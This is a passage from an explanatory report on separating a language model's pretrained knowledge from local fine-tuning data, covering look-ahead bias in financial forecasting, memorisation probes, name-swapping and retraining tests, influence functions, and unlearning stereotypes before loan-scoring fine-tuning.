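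Even the 17% could include ordinary improvement, since the 2024 model did slightly better than the 2013 one on general language tests. Yan and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the gap, partly because another family of dated models performed steadily across its versions after 2014. That family, with 4 billion weights, showed a similar gain of about 10% in its base version, while a third family showed no significant gain. The bias looks real but modest for this kind of task, though larger models may store more outcomes.

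### When future data make forecasts worse

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, found that leaked information made forecasting models look worse, contrary to what one would expect. They used versions of Chronos and TimesFM, which forecast from numbers instead of text. Other researchers had trained these versions from scratch on daily company returns, with a separate version for each yearly cutoff, and Chen, Chen and colleagues did no fine-tuning. The models forecast stock market returns in the United States and 13 other countries, from one month to a year ahead.

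For a forecast of 2010, the version with no future data was trained on data up to the end of 2009. The researchers compared it with versions trained on data through 2010, 2011 and 2012, and gave every version the same history of past returns. The extra training data changed the forecasts considerably. In the largest TimesFM model, adding the first future year reversed the predicted direction of the US market in 28% of months.

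Those changes mostly made the forecasts worse. In models trained on US companies, the versions with future data had larger errors in 18 of 20 combinations of model and forecasting horizon. Adding a year of data that ended before the forecast date slightly reduced the average error, but adding the next year's data increased it. Investors would have been worse off too. Chen and colleagues calculated the guaranteed return that a cautious investor would accept in place of each portfolio. With future-trained forecasts, the median was 1.77 percentage points a year lower in the United States and 2.14 points lower abroad.

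A short calculation shows how extra information can hurt. Let e be the honest forecast's error, meaning the outcome minus the forecast, and let D be the change that the later version makes to the forecast. The squared error then falls by:

> 2eD − D²

Suppose the honest forecast is 1% and the market returns 4%, so the error e is 3 points. Raising the forecast by 2 points reduces the squared error by 8. Raising the forecast by 7 points, or lowering it by 1, increases the squared error by 7. A revision helps only if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the size of the original error. The later versions made big revisions that were poorly matched to the errors.

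The effect of future data depended on what else was in the training data. The table gives the median change in accuracy as a percentage of the squared error of a plain historical average. Positive figures mean future data helped.

| Training data | US market | 13 other markets |
|---|---|---|
| US company returns | −5.94 | −5.19 |
| Company returns worldwide | +1.37 | −0.16 |
| Worldwide returns and common investment factors | −3.64 | +0.35 |

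The calculation accounts for the losses but not for why the first future year should be worse than the year before it. The 14 markets are also less independent than they look, because they rise and fall together and the same few models produced all the forecasts.

The numerical models gained less from later data than the language models did, plausibly because a column of past returns lacks the cues found in a headline. A headline names a company and often describes an event, which a language model can match with later articles. A numerical model trained on data from 2010 may learn how markets generally behaved that year without being able to recall what happened next. The later data then changes only the model's general expectations, which may suit the earlier period badly. A test with this fault can overstate or understate performance, so an analyst cannot correct it by simply lowering the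 score.

### Filtering out remembered forecasts

If memory contaminates only some forecasts, an investor might try to find and discard those. Membership inference is a family of methods for guessing whether a text was in a model's training data, usually from the probabilities the model assigns to the text's words. In *MemGuard-Alpha*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested five such methods on seven frozen models, from GPT-2 (2019) to Qwen2.5 7B (2024), using 42,800 prompts about 50 large US companies.

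The combined score perfectly separated dates before and after each model's training cutoff, with an AUROC of 1.000. But one of its inputs was the distance between the date and the cutoff, which already determines whether the date falls before or after it.

The researchers then removed that factor and ran a harder test, checking whether the scores for a single prompt about a single date could identify which of the seven models had that date in their training period. The best methods seemed almost perfect, with an AUROC of 0.99. However, Qwen2.5 7B assigns nearly any text a higher probability than GPT-2 does and also has a much later cutoff, so the scores reflected general differences between the models rather than memory of the date. Once Roy and colleagues put each model's scores on a common scale, the AUROC fell to between 0.487 and 0.537, about chance level.

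One model, TinyLlama, still seemed to show real detection, with an AUROC of 0.93. If memory were responsible, the AUROC should have stayed high for prompts dated close to the cutoff, which are otherwise alike. Within three months of the cutoff it was 0.38, so the high score probably reflected gradual changes in the prompts over the years.

Filtering did little for investment returns either. The unfiltered forecasts had a Sharpe ratio of 0.22 after trading costs. Roy and colleagues conclude that no filter improved on this, although two of theirs scored 0.30 and 0.37. With only 277 trading dates, these differences could easily be due to chance, and they estimate that they would need about 862. Dropping the weakest model, without trying to detect memory, gave 0.38. Holding all the shares gave 0.96, so the forecasts had little value even before filtering.

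An earlier version of the study reported a Sharpe ratio of 4.11 for the filter. Roy and colleagues withdrew that result after finding, among other errors, that they had charged trading costs to the competing strategies but not to their own.

These failures do not directly apply to Gao and colleagues' recall query, because it tests whether the model can recall the outcome itself, whereas membership inference measures how familiar the wording is. A model can assign a high probability to a sentence about Apple's share price without having learned what the price did next.

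### Expectations about trends

Even when a model has not memorized the outcome, what it learned in pretraining about how numbers behave still affects its forecasts. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, tested Qwen3-32B (2025) on artificial series in which the best possible forecast was known. In some series each value was unrelated to the one before, and in others each value was the previous one plus a random change. The model received 40 past values and forecast the next ones over 40 rounds.

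The frozen model overreacted to recent values in every kind of series, and most strongly where recent values carried no information. In those series, when the model raised its forecast by 10, the outcome was on average about 4.6 below the forecast. Human volunteers in an earlier experiment had overreacted in the same pattern.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model with LoRA on about 30,000 examples that paired a series with its ideal forecast. On new series, the figure fell from 4.6 to 0.7, indistinguishable from zero. The new series were the same kinds as the training series, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would do as well on unfamiliar kinds.

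A repeat of the exercise used real shares from the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The prompt gave twelve months of returns without names or dates, which left the model few clues for recalling the actual outcomes. If one share had returned 10 percentage points more than another in the latest month, the frozen model's forecast for it was about 3.9 points higher. After fine-tuning on returns from 2001 to 2011, its forecast was 1.2 points *lower* in tests on 2016 to 2024. The model had learned from the records that shares with high recent returns tend to do worse afterwards.

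This comes close to directly demonstrating that pretrained knowledge can override data in the prompt and that training can correct the problem. The frozen model still expected trends to continue after seeing forty values in the prompt, and earlier studies had found that instructions to reason more carefully made little difference. Training on outcomes reversed that expectation. Gao and colleagues suspect that it comes from financial journalism and investment forums in the pretraining text, perhaps reinforced by human feedback, but their experiment cannot separate these sources because they started from a post-trained model. The change from 3.9 to −1.2 shows only that the rule changed direction, since the right size depends on how strongly returns actually reverse.

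### Adapting a forecaster to one series

Organisations can forecast demand, energy or sales with models pretrained on large collections of numerical series. *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (Jerome and Simon, 2026) compares six of these models with four simple methods on 30 public datasets. The researchers trained the simple methods, which included repeating last season's figures and standard statistical models, on 2% to 100% of the training period. In the table, an error of 1 equals the typical error from repeating last season's values during that period.

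| Series | Training records | Best frozen model | Best simple method, all records | Records at which a simple method first won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket sales, weekly | 54 | 0.227 | 0.232 | Never |
| Australian electricity demand, half-hourly | 138,441 | 0.337 | 0.740 | Never |
| Hospital data, monthly | 50 | 1.218 | 0.831 | 25 |
| Tourism, monthly | 145 | 1.364 | 1.108 | 29 |
| Solar power, every 10 minutes | 31,536 | 1.339 | 1.133 | 630 |
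| Wind power, every minute | 316,224 | 0.269 | 0.230 | 6,324 |

The best frozen model beat simple methods at every training size on 16 of the 30 datasets. Simple methods caught up on the other 14, and on six of those they needed no more than 5% of the records. The training size at which they caught up ranged from 21 records to more than 22,000. Jerome and Simon tried to predict this size from features such as the length of the series and the strength of its seasons, but their predictions did worse than always choosing the pretrained model. They recommend a small trial on the organisation's own data instead.

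The comparison favours general knowledge in some respects. The frozen models received the recent history as input no matter how few training records the simple methods had, so the frozen models used local data too. Where a dataset held many series, the researchers averaged up to 200 of them into one, which removes the quirks of a particular shop or hospital that a general model would miss. The datasets are also well known, and some may have been in the models' pretraining data, which would reintroduce look-ahead bias.

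Fine-tuning helped little overall. With LoRA, the median improvement over the best frozen model was 0.6%. Results were more than 5% better on three datasets and more than 5% worse on 11, and on one short weekly series the error rose by 52%. Full fine-tuning beat the frozen models on only nine datasets. But Jerome and Simon used one learning rate for every dataset and did not use separate data to decide when to stop training. Poorly chosen learning rates can explain much of LoRA's apparent weakness in language models, and they may do so here too.

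*Modèles de Fondation et Ajustement* (2025) is more favourable, reporting that fine-tuning generally improves on frozen forecasts, especially over long horizons. In *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025) instead compare fine-tuned models with smaller ones built for the task. On real data that the pretrained models had not seen, the fine-tuned models did not consistently outperform the smaller ones by enough to justify their size. They also found that a frozen model's skill depended heavily on the subjects in its pretraining data. A frozen model should therefore work better for an electricity company, whose kind of data appears in the public collections, than for a business whose sales resemble nothing in them.

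None of these studies tests a sudden change in local conditions. Suppose a café sells 100 lunches a day until the office next door closes, and then sells 40 a day for three weeks. A model that expects dips to recover might forecast 80. A model that extends recent trends, as Qwen3-32B did, might forecast 20. Both would be applying a general expectation, while the café owner, who knows about the office, would forecast 40. Such mistakes would barely lower average accuracy over a long test period, because changes like this are rare.

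### One-off events

The case for general knowledge is strongest when no comparable records exist. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which AI systems and experienced human forecasters give probabilities for future events. One question in spring 2026 was whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. No local dataset existed to train a model for that question. Look-ahead bias was also impossible, because the outcome had not yet happened.

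AI systems have improved quickly at forecasting. Metaculus compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots, on a scale where zero means they did equally well. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The last two gaps are too small to distinguish from chance. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

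*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that on 20 August 2026 a bot was leading the separate Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, and that bots held five of the top ten places. AFP reported in October that AI systems had finished first and second. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) describes a similar result on another set of questions.

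These scores depended on more than pretraining. Metaculus enters its own bots, which are frozen models with a standard prompt and a summary of recent news. None of them reached the top ten in the spring tournament. The winner ran several news searches and research tools in parallel and combined repeated forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists one in-house bot in that season's Cup, which came 33rd. The contests did not include matched versions of the best bots without news, so nobody can say how much of their skill comes from general knowledge rather than current information.

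The standard prompt also tells the in-house bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. This is another general expectation added by hand, and it probably works well across hundreds of questions about elections and company filings. The café's case is different because it has years of its own sales figures, and a news search is unlikely to reveal that the office next door closed.

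## Tests that show which source drives a prediction

A lender that finds an odd score will often begin with feature attribution, which divides a prediction among its inputs. Attribution can show that the word "seasonal" raised an applicant's score, but not whether the model learned that word's weight in pretraining or from the lender's records.

In the small loan regression, for example, the "gig worker" flag has a weight of 1.2, which multiplies a gig worker's odds of default by 3.3. Suppose one lender has never lent to a gig worker, so its fine-tuned model still has the pretrained weight. Another lender has records of several hundred gig workers, and their odds of default really are 3.3 times as high. Attribution assigns 1.2 points of a gig worker's score to the flag in both models, but only the second lender has evidence for that weight.

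Running attribution before and after fine-tuning doesn't show which source drives a prediction. If an attribution weight stays the same, either the fine-tuning records had no effect on it or they were consistent with it. Looking inside the model has the same limit. In the mortgage study, internal signals showed that Gemma 3 distinguished Black names from white names, but not where it had learned to do so. To separate pretrained knowledge from fine-tuning data, a test must either use a case where the two lead to different predictions or change one while keeping the other fixed.

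### Comparing three models

The test that takes the least work requires no extra training of the language model. A lender scores the same new applicants with the language model before fine-tuning, the fine-tuned model, and a simple model trained only on local records. It then looks at groups of applicants for which the untuned model and the simple model disagree.

For the coastal lender's seasonal workers, the untuned model predicts 12%, the simple model 4% and the fine-tuned model 11%. Fine-tuning has therefore moved the prediction (12 − 11) / (12 − 4), or one eighth, of the way to the local figure. A share near 0 suggests that pretraining drives the prediction, while a share near 1 suggests that the local records do. If the fine-tuned model predicts less than 4% or more than 12%, it may have learned poorly or found a pattern that the simple model missed.

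Comparing groups is safer than comparing individuals. If the lender picks the 50 applicants on whom the two models differ most, it will pick many whose simple-model scores are wrong by chance. The fine-tuned model will then look closer to the prior than it is. The lender can avoid this by choosing the groups in advance. It should also give both trained models the same information, because a language model that reads loan officers' notes may differ from the simple model because the notes contain useful local information.

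Comparison with the untuned model can also mislead, since that model may do badly only because it has not learned the task's format. Gorla and Puduppully allowed for this in their re-analysis of Tabula-8B by fine-tuning another copy of its base model, Llama 3 8B (2024), on 50,000 general instructions and no tables. They gave Tabula-8B, the base model and the instruction-tuned copy four in-context examples from each of 119 classification tables.

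The base model was right 47.7% of the time, the instruction-trained copy 58.6% and Tabula-8B 63.5%. Training on general instructions alone therefore produced almost 11 points, or 69%, of Tabula-8B's 15.9-point gain. Excluding five tables that had leaked into Tabula-8B's training data raised the share to 73%. Comparing Tabula-8B only with the base model would have made the whole gain look like the result of training on tables.

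The 69% is approximate because the two models were fine-tuned separately, and training on tables may have produced its first 11 points in a different way from training on instructions. But the result shows that a model can gain 11 points without training on tables.

Format mattered even more when the models had to place a number, such as a share price, in one of four ranges. Tabula-8B beat always guessing the most common answer by 34.0 points on average, and the instruction-trained copy beat it by 5.6. After the copy trained on 10,000 more examples of the format, taken from other tables, its margin rose to 25.8 points. Tabula-8B's remaining advantage over the copy came entirely from 12 of the 26 tables. These held stock and financial data, a type that Gorla and Puduppully had found in Tabula-8B's training data.

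A lender can use the same control by fine-tuning a second copy of its model on an unrelated table, written in the loan template. That copy learns how to answer without being trained on the lender's borrowers, so its scores are a better estimate of the pretrained prior. The unrelated table should have a similar share of "yes" answers to the loan data, or the copy may learn the wrong overall rate.

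### Hiding or exchanging names

General knowledge affects a prediction through words and familiar values. If the lender replaces "employment: seasonal" with "feature 2: category B" throughout, the records keep the same statistical pattern but no longer mention seasonal work. When Zou and Liu hid the names and the task description, their regressions lost the whole benefit of the language model's prior.

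With a fine-tuned model, the lender also has to train a second copy on records with the names hidden. If it hides them only in testing, predictions may change just because the text is unfamiliar. If the copy trained with real names predicts 11% for seasonal workers and the copy trained with neutral names predicts 5%, the wording accounts for the difference.

Bordt and colleagues used four versions of each table to separate memorisation from general knowledge. The second changed irrelevant digits slightly, which makes a memorised row harder to recognise. The third also reworded the names without changing their meaning and rounded the numbers. The fourth had neutral names, codes in place of words, and rescaled numbers. The table gives the accuracy of frozen GPT-4 with 20 in-context examples.

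| Table | Original | Digits changed | Reworded | Names hidden, numbers rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic passengers (memorised) | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Iris flowers (memorised) | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Intensive care (new) | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Credit applicants (not public) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Commuting (new) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.48 |

The fall from 0.96 to 0.82 on the Titanic data suggests that the model had memorised passengers. On the last three tables, only the final version caused a fall, which suggests that the model relied on general knowledge there. GPT-4 could still learn a little from bare numbers. On artificial problems with two features, it roughly matched a logistic regression but fell behind as the number of features grew. With eight features and 200 examples, it did about as well as copying the answer of the most similar example.

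Newer models also depend on names. In *From Prompts to Trees*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested frozen versions of DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5 72B and Gemma 2 27B (all 2024) and Llama 4 Maverick (2025) without in-context examples. In experiments from October 2026 on six fairly recent tables, hiding the names lowered accuracy in 22 of 24 comparisons, and the average drop across all 24 was 20.14 percentage points. Two of the tables were synthetic and dated from 2025, so the models are unlikely to have memorised them.

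The average loss of 20 points overstates what the column names contribute, because Qiu and colleagues also replaced the outcomes with "Class 0" and "Class 1". Without examples, a model cannot match these labels to the outcomes. On a table with two grades of brain tumour, three of the models fell from 85–89% accuracy to 33–35%, so reversing their answers would have made about two thirds of them correct. Without that table, the average loss is 16 points. A lender that runs this test should keep the outcome labels readable.

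In November 2026, Ma, Chen and colleagues ran a more careful test in *Variable names provide priors*. They gave five frozen models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 (both 2025), up to 100 in-context examples from each of 20 scientific tables. They measured R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. With five examples, correct column names raised the median R² by 0.343, the same names on the wrong columns raised it by only 0.046, and names from an unrelated field lowered it by 0.063. With 100 examples, correct names added only 0.04.

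In another experiment, Ma and colleagues built tasks from physical formulas and gave two inputs identical values in every example, so the examples could not show which input had which effect. The models' predictions depended on the inputs' names, and swapping the two names reversed the predicted relationship.

A lender can exchange words in the same way, by training a copy of its model on records in which "seasonal" and "permanent" are swapped. The borrowers and their outcomes are unchanged, so a model that relied only on the records would give each borrower the same score as before. If the predicted risk for seasonal workers drops from 11% to 5% when the text calls them permanent, the change in wording caused the drop.

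Swapping column names shows whether the names affect predictions, but not whether the correct names help. In *Beyond Correctness*, Sheem, Lee and colleagues (2026) separated the two questions by re-running Hegselmann and colleagues' experiments with T0. On the German credit data, with no training examples, AUROC was 0.066 lower when the names were on the wrong columns than when they were correct. Neutral names did as well as the correct ones, so the wrong names had lowered performance and the correct names had not improved it. They then examined 18 published claims that names or similar knowledge had improved predictions, and found that only one rested on a comparison that could clearly support it.

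They also measured how fine-tuning changes the benefit of correct names. Averaged over nine tables, correct names beat neutral ones by 0.088 in AUROC before fine-tuning and by 0.007 after fine-tuning on 512 examples. On four of the nine tables, correct names appeared to help under some assignments of the neutral labels and to hurt under others, though the reversal was statistically clear on only one table. Trying several sets of labels is therefore worthwhile. A near-zero average also doesn't rule out pretrained knowledge overriding the fine-tuning data in one group, particularly because AUROC measures only ranking.

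### Changing the records and retraining

The most direct test changes one group's outcomes in the local data and measures how much the prediction changes. In a hypothetical case, 10% of a group's 400 past loans ended in default, and the fine-tuned model predicts an average risk of 14% for new applicants from the group. The lender copies its training data, raises the group's default rate to 20% in the copy, and fine-tunes the original pretrained model on it with the same settings. The new model predicts an average risk of 18%.

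If each prediction is a weighted average of the local rate and a fixed prior, the weight on the local data is:

> (18 − 14) / (20 − 10) = 0.4

The prior has the remaining weight of 0.6, and the first prediction gives its value:

> 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × prior = 14%
>
> prior = (14% − 4%) / 0.6 = 16.7%

A model that relied only on the records would have predicted 10% and then 20%, while one that ignored them would have made the same prediction both times. Under the counting rule, if 400 loans get a weight of 0.4, the prior counts as much as 600 loans.

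The result doesn't depend much on the choice of scale. Using log odds, the scale on which a logistic regression adds up evidence, gives a weight of 0.37 and a prior of 16.9%. Another run with a local default rate of 30% can test whether the weight is constant. If it is, the prediction should be about 22%.

A weight below 1 can have causes other than pretraining, because many ordinary methods also pull a small group's estimate towards the average for all borrowers. If 17% of all this lender's borrowers default, the implied prior of 16.7% could be that average. The lender should therefore repeat the experiment with a simple model, or with the same network started from random weights. If those models' predictions shift almost as much as the data, the pull in the fine-tuned model probably comes from pretraining. Pretraining is also a more likely source if the untuned model predicts about 17%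 for the group and the lender's own average is quite different.

How the lender changes the records can also affect the result. It could relabel 40 randomly chosen repaid loans as defaults, raising the number of defaults from 40 to 80. But those borrowers would look reliable, and the model might learn less from them than from real defaulters. The lender could instead replace 40 repaid loans with second copies of the 40 real defaults, which keeps the pattern realistic but repeats the same few people. If both methods give a similar weight, the choice between them doesn't matter.

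Fine-tuning results also vary from run to run. If the group's average prediction has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point between runs, the weight of 0.4 has a margin of error of about 0.28 with one run of each version and about 0.13 with five runs of each.

Retraining on altered records can also show that a prior can be changed, as it did for the racial gap in GPT-4o mini's COMPAS predictions. Researchers can test frozen models more easily by altering the in-context examples, as in the label-flipping experiment with GPT-3.5. Ma and colleagues replaced some of their examples with ones that contradicted the names and calculated how much weight each model still gave to the names. Predictions moved steadily towards the contradicting examples, and four of the five models roughly followed Bayes' rule. These weights apply only to prompting, and a fine-tuned version of the same model could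 have quite different ones.

### Checking for memorised records

Memorisation needs checking mainly for tables that have been public, such as benchmarks. The check takes hundreds of queries and no training. It should use the model from before fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned model was trained on the local records.

Bordt and colleagues developed four probes, which they released in a software package called tabmemcheck:

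- The header test gives the model the first rows of a file and asks for the next ones.
- The row completion test does the same from a random place in the file.
- The feature completion test hides one highly distinctive value in a row, such as a name or a long decimal, and asks for it.
- The first token test asks only for the beginning of the next row.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could continue the opening rows of all six older public tables. The probes also found evidence that the models could reproduce rows or values from elsewhere in four of these tables, including Titanic and Iris, but found no such evidence for the Adult census table. The probes found no evidence of either ability for the five newer or restricted tables.

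Success on these probes is strong evidence that a model has stored the data, since no one can guess a long decimal by general reasoning. Failure is only weak evidence against it, because the prompt may not bring out everything the model has stored. In *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025) found that six open models failed to complete any of 250 rows from Adult. They then turned the task into five-option multiple-choice questions, some asking for the missing values in a row and others asking which of five rows was real.

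On this easier test, every open model for which Silvestri and colleagues list results beat random guessing on Adult. Most or all of the models also did so on the Titanic, Iris and credit card default tables, but none did on the other four public tables. They call a table contaminated if a model beats random guessing on it. A model could do that using only general knowledge, such as that a person with a doctorate is unlikely to be 17. To help separate memorization from general knowledge, they repeated the questions with resampled columns, exchanged values and hidden names. Performance on the Titanic data fell sharply when they exchanged the values or hid the names, but a model using only general knowledge would also do worse then.

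Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, used a test that needs only ordinary predictions. They removed every example of one class from the prompt and asked a frozen Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) to classify rows from that class. A conventional model scores zero because it cannot predict a class it has never seen. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled the missing class almost perfectly on the Iris and breast cancer tables, and did well on two others.

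Garnelo and Czarnecki treat this as direct evidence of memorisation, but the classes were numbers, so the model may have guessed the next one. A language model that sees only classes 0 and 1, followed by rows unlike either, could reasonably guess 2. Running the same probe on a private table would show how often such guesses succeed.

When the training data are public, researchers can search them for the test data. Gorla and Puduppully found all 753 rows of a test table on women's employment in Tabula-8B's training data, including the answers. Another test was to predict the day of the week on which people had exercised. None of its rows appeared in the training data, but one of its dates appeared with the correct weekday in 844 unrelated records, which a search for copied rows would have missed.

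Familiar facts can also override a correct local record. *Cleaning or Recalling?* (2026) tests this in data cleaning, where a model corrects errors in a table. It counts how often the model changes a correct entry to match a familiar fact, separately from arbitrary changes. An organisation could run a similar check on entries that are unusual but correct.

### Tracing influence to training examples

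An influence function estimates, without retraining the model, how a prediction would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. The usual version covers a single stage of training. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends it to trace a fine-tuned model's prediction back to the pretraining text.

For a model with a single weight, the calculation is, apart from its sign and a constant:

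> influence = a × 1 / (f + α) × 1 / p × b

- b is how strongly the pretraining example pushes on the weight.
- p is how firmly the pretraining data as a whole hold the weight in place.
- f is how firmly the local records hold it in place.
- α is the strength of an assumed pull towards the pretrained weight.
- a is how much the prediction changes when the weight changes.

If the lender has no gig workers on file, f is zero for the "gig worker" weight, so the pretraining example keeps its full influence. If f is nine times α, a tenth of that influence remains.

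The method depends on several approximations. Ordinary fine-tuning has no built-in pull towards the pretrained weights, so Bao and colleagues add one afterwards. They checked two pairs of models and found that fine-tuning had moved the weights by no more than 8% of their original size, which makes assuming such a pull reasonable for those models. In a real model, p and f are also tables with a row and a column for every weight, so for 3 billion weights each would have 9 billion billion entries. Bao and colleagues therefore treat each layer separately and build its part of the table from much smaller ones.

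Even the smaller tables take up three to five times as much storage as the weights they describe. On a test model with only 1.6 million weights, preparation took 1.2 hours. Scoring 500 training examples for one prediction then took under four seconds, compared with 15 minutes for a reference method. The two methods' rankings had a correlation of 0.61, so the faster method loses a good deal of accuracy.

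Scoring a whole pretraining collection would still take about as much computation as another pass of training, so Bao and colleagues score only documents that are similar in meaning to the question. This suits a question about a single fact better than it suits a lender, because what a model learned about seasonal workers probably comes from many documents that each have a tiny influence, and some of them may not resemble a loan application.

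Bao and colleagues tested the method by asking BLOOMZ-560m (2022) factual questions whose source sentences they knew. With suitable settings, the multi-stage version ranked the right sentences higher than the single-stage version and simple text matching did, but they describe even the best results as far from perfect. They did not remove the top-ranked documents and retrain the model, which would have tested influence more directly.

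An influential document does not have to support the answer. When dolly-v2-3b (2023) answered that fortune cookies come from China, the top-ranked Wikipedia article said the cookies are not a Chinese tradition and described a similar cookie from Kyoto.

Running this test requires the pretraining data, because both b and p come from the pretraining examples. The calculation also uses the weights from before and after fine-tuning. Most commercial developers release neither the data nor the weights, and many open models come with weights only. The test is possible for models such as OLMo 2, whose developers publish the training text.

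A lender can still trace a prediction to its own fine-tuning records. If the records of a few seasonal workers who defaulted account for most of an applicant's high risk score, the local data are a likely source. But attribution scores, which estimate how much each record influenced a prediction, are rough. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) tested one attribution method on GPT-2 (2019). Scores calculated from the model before fine-tuning were about as good for choosing fine-tuning examples as scores calculated after it. Both only weakly predicted the effect of changing the training set, with a correlation of about 0.16.

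### A procedure with API access only

1. Fit a simple model to the local records. Score the same new cases with it and with the language model, before and after fine-tuning if the provider offers it. Note the model version, because an update can change the prior.
2. Find groups of reasonable size for which the untuned model and the simple model disagree, and calculate how far the final predictions have moved towards the local figure.
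3. Repeat the predictions for those groups with neutral names and then with exchanged category words. Keep the outcome labels readable. For a fine-tuned model, make the same changes in the training records and fine-tune again.
4. Change one group's outcome rate in a copy of the records and fine-tune again, several times for each version. Without access to fine-tuning, change the rate among the in-context examples, and apply the result only to prompting.
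5. If any of the test data have been public, alter some irrelevant digits and check whether accuracy falls.

### A procedure for a team that holds the weights

1. Make the same three-way comparison, and add a copy of the model fine-tuned on an unrelated table in the same template.
2. For each group that still looks wrong, retrain with at least three different local rates and several random seeds. Do the same with a simple model or a randomly started network, and compare the implied prior with the untuned model's prediction.
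3. Retrain with neutral names to find out whether the prior enters through the wording.
4. For a few disputed decisions, trace influence to the local records, and remove the top-ranked ones and retrain to confirm the result. Trace influence to pretraining documents only if the developer has published them.

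## Ways to change the balance between general knowledge and local data

If tests confirm that general knowledge is holding the coastal lender's score for seasonal workers at 11%, the lender can weaken that knowledge before fine-tuning, change the training records, or leave the model unchanged and adjust how much its predictions count. If the model ranks applicants well but assumes the wrong base rate, the base-rate correction will fix the scores without any training.

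### Removing a stereotype before fine-tuning

Unlearning is extra training that weakens a chosen association in a model. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2025) tested it on post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Phi-3 Mini (all 2024). It compared the probabilities of "women" and "men" as answers to questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" Before unlearning, Llama gave the stereotyped answer an average probability of 0.78 and the other answer 0.22.

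Ordinary unlearning makes the stereotyped answer less probable and the opposite one more probable, and it doesn't stop when the two are equal. In Gemma and Phi-3 it reversed the stereotype, giving the opposite answer a probability of almost 1. Arzaghi and colleagues added a penalty based on the squared difference between the two probabilities, which pushes them towards being equal, and another for changes in the model's output on neutral questions. With both penalties, unlearning reduced the gap by 85% to 93%.

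The researchers then fine-tuned each model with LoRA on three tabular datasets, with and without unlearning first. The table below shows the gap in stereotyped answers and, for each dataset, the equalised odds gap between men and women. Unlike the equal opportunity gap, the equalised odds gap also covers mistakes about people who do not merit the favourable decision. In each cell, the figure without unlearning comes first.

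| Model | Stereotyped answers | Employment | Income (Adult) | German credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.560, 0.059 | 0.275, 0.265 | 0.300, 0.280 | 0.130, 0.240 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.614, 0.092 | 0.258, 0.244 | 0.315, 0.280 | 0.221, 0.167 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.418, 0.029 | 0.318, 0.288 | 0.399, 0.362 | 0.214, 0.109 |

The gap in decisions shrank in every model on both employment and income, but only by an average of 6% and 9% respectively. The German credit results are erratic, and the models learned little from that dataset. About 70% of the people in it are good risks, so approving everyone would be about 70% accurate. None of the fine-tuned models in the table reached 70%, while a logistic regression on the original columns reached 74%.

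Arzaghi and colleagues report a statistically significant improvement in equalised odds (p = 0.019). A sign test gives this value when eight of nine comparisons improve, however small the improvements are, so the result is reasonable evidence that unlearning helps but not that the effect is large.

Steed and colleagues had found that altering RoBERTa before fine-tuning left its pattern of errors across occupations almost unchanged. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Steed and colleagues' main measure was a correlation, which would stay at 1 even if every gap shrank by 9%. Several differences could explain the rest:

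- **Model.** The newer models are far larger than RoBERTa and have had post-training.
- **Task.** Biographies contain indirect signs of gender throughout, from which fine-tuning can relearn a stereotype. The tables state sex in one column.
- **Method.** Arzaghi and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA, whose small correction may leave more of the unlearning in place.

Neither study varied these one at a time, but Arzaghi and colleagues ran a version without fine-tuning, in which the frozen model turned each row into numbers and a logistic regression made the decision. Unlearning reduced the equalised odds gap in this version by an average of 6% on employment and 3% on income. If fine-tuning had been undoing the unlearning, the frozen models should have shown a larger benefit than the fine-tuned ones, so most of the gap probably came from the local records.

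In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) corrected RoBERTa's bias while training it on one task, then fine-tuned it on another without further correction. In hate speech detection, their measure of excess false alarms on sentences that name social groups fell from 11.5 to 6.9 on one dataset and from 20.0 to 12.2 on another. But training on the first task without correcting bias also lowered it, to 8.3 and 14.0, so roughly three quarters of the gain came from the extra training. Correcting bias during the final fine-tuning lowered it further, to 3.8 and 4.2. When the task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to, correcting bias only in the earlier training left the model with slightly more gender bias than ordinary fine-tuning did.

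Unlearning requires access to the weights and a list of the associations to remove, but a developer can do it once and reuse the model for many tasks. It is a poor fit for the coastal lender. A model should sensibly be as likely to associate loan trouble with men as with women, but seasonal workers do default more often nationally. Unlearning that association would not teach the model the local default rate of 4%, which still has to come from the lender's records.

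### Changing the fine-tuning records

The lender could instead make its seasonal workers' records count for more. Under the counting rule, the model's 11% implied that the prior was worth 1,050 records against the lender's 150. If the lender includes each seasonal worker's record four times, there are 600 records with 24 defaults, and the estimate becomes:

> (126 + 24) / (1,050 + 600) = 9.1%

Ten copies of each would give 7.3%, though a neural network's estimate will not match this arithmetic exactly. The copies contain no new information, and if one of the six defaults was a fluke, ten copies make it ten times as influential.

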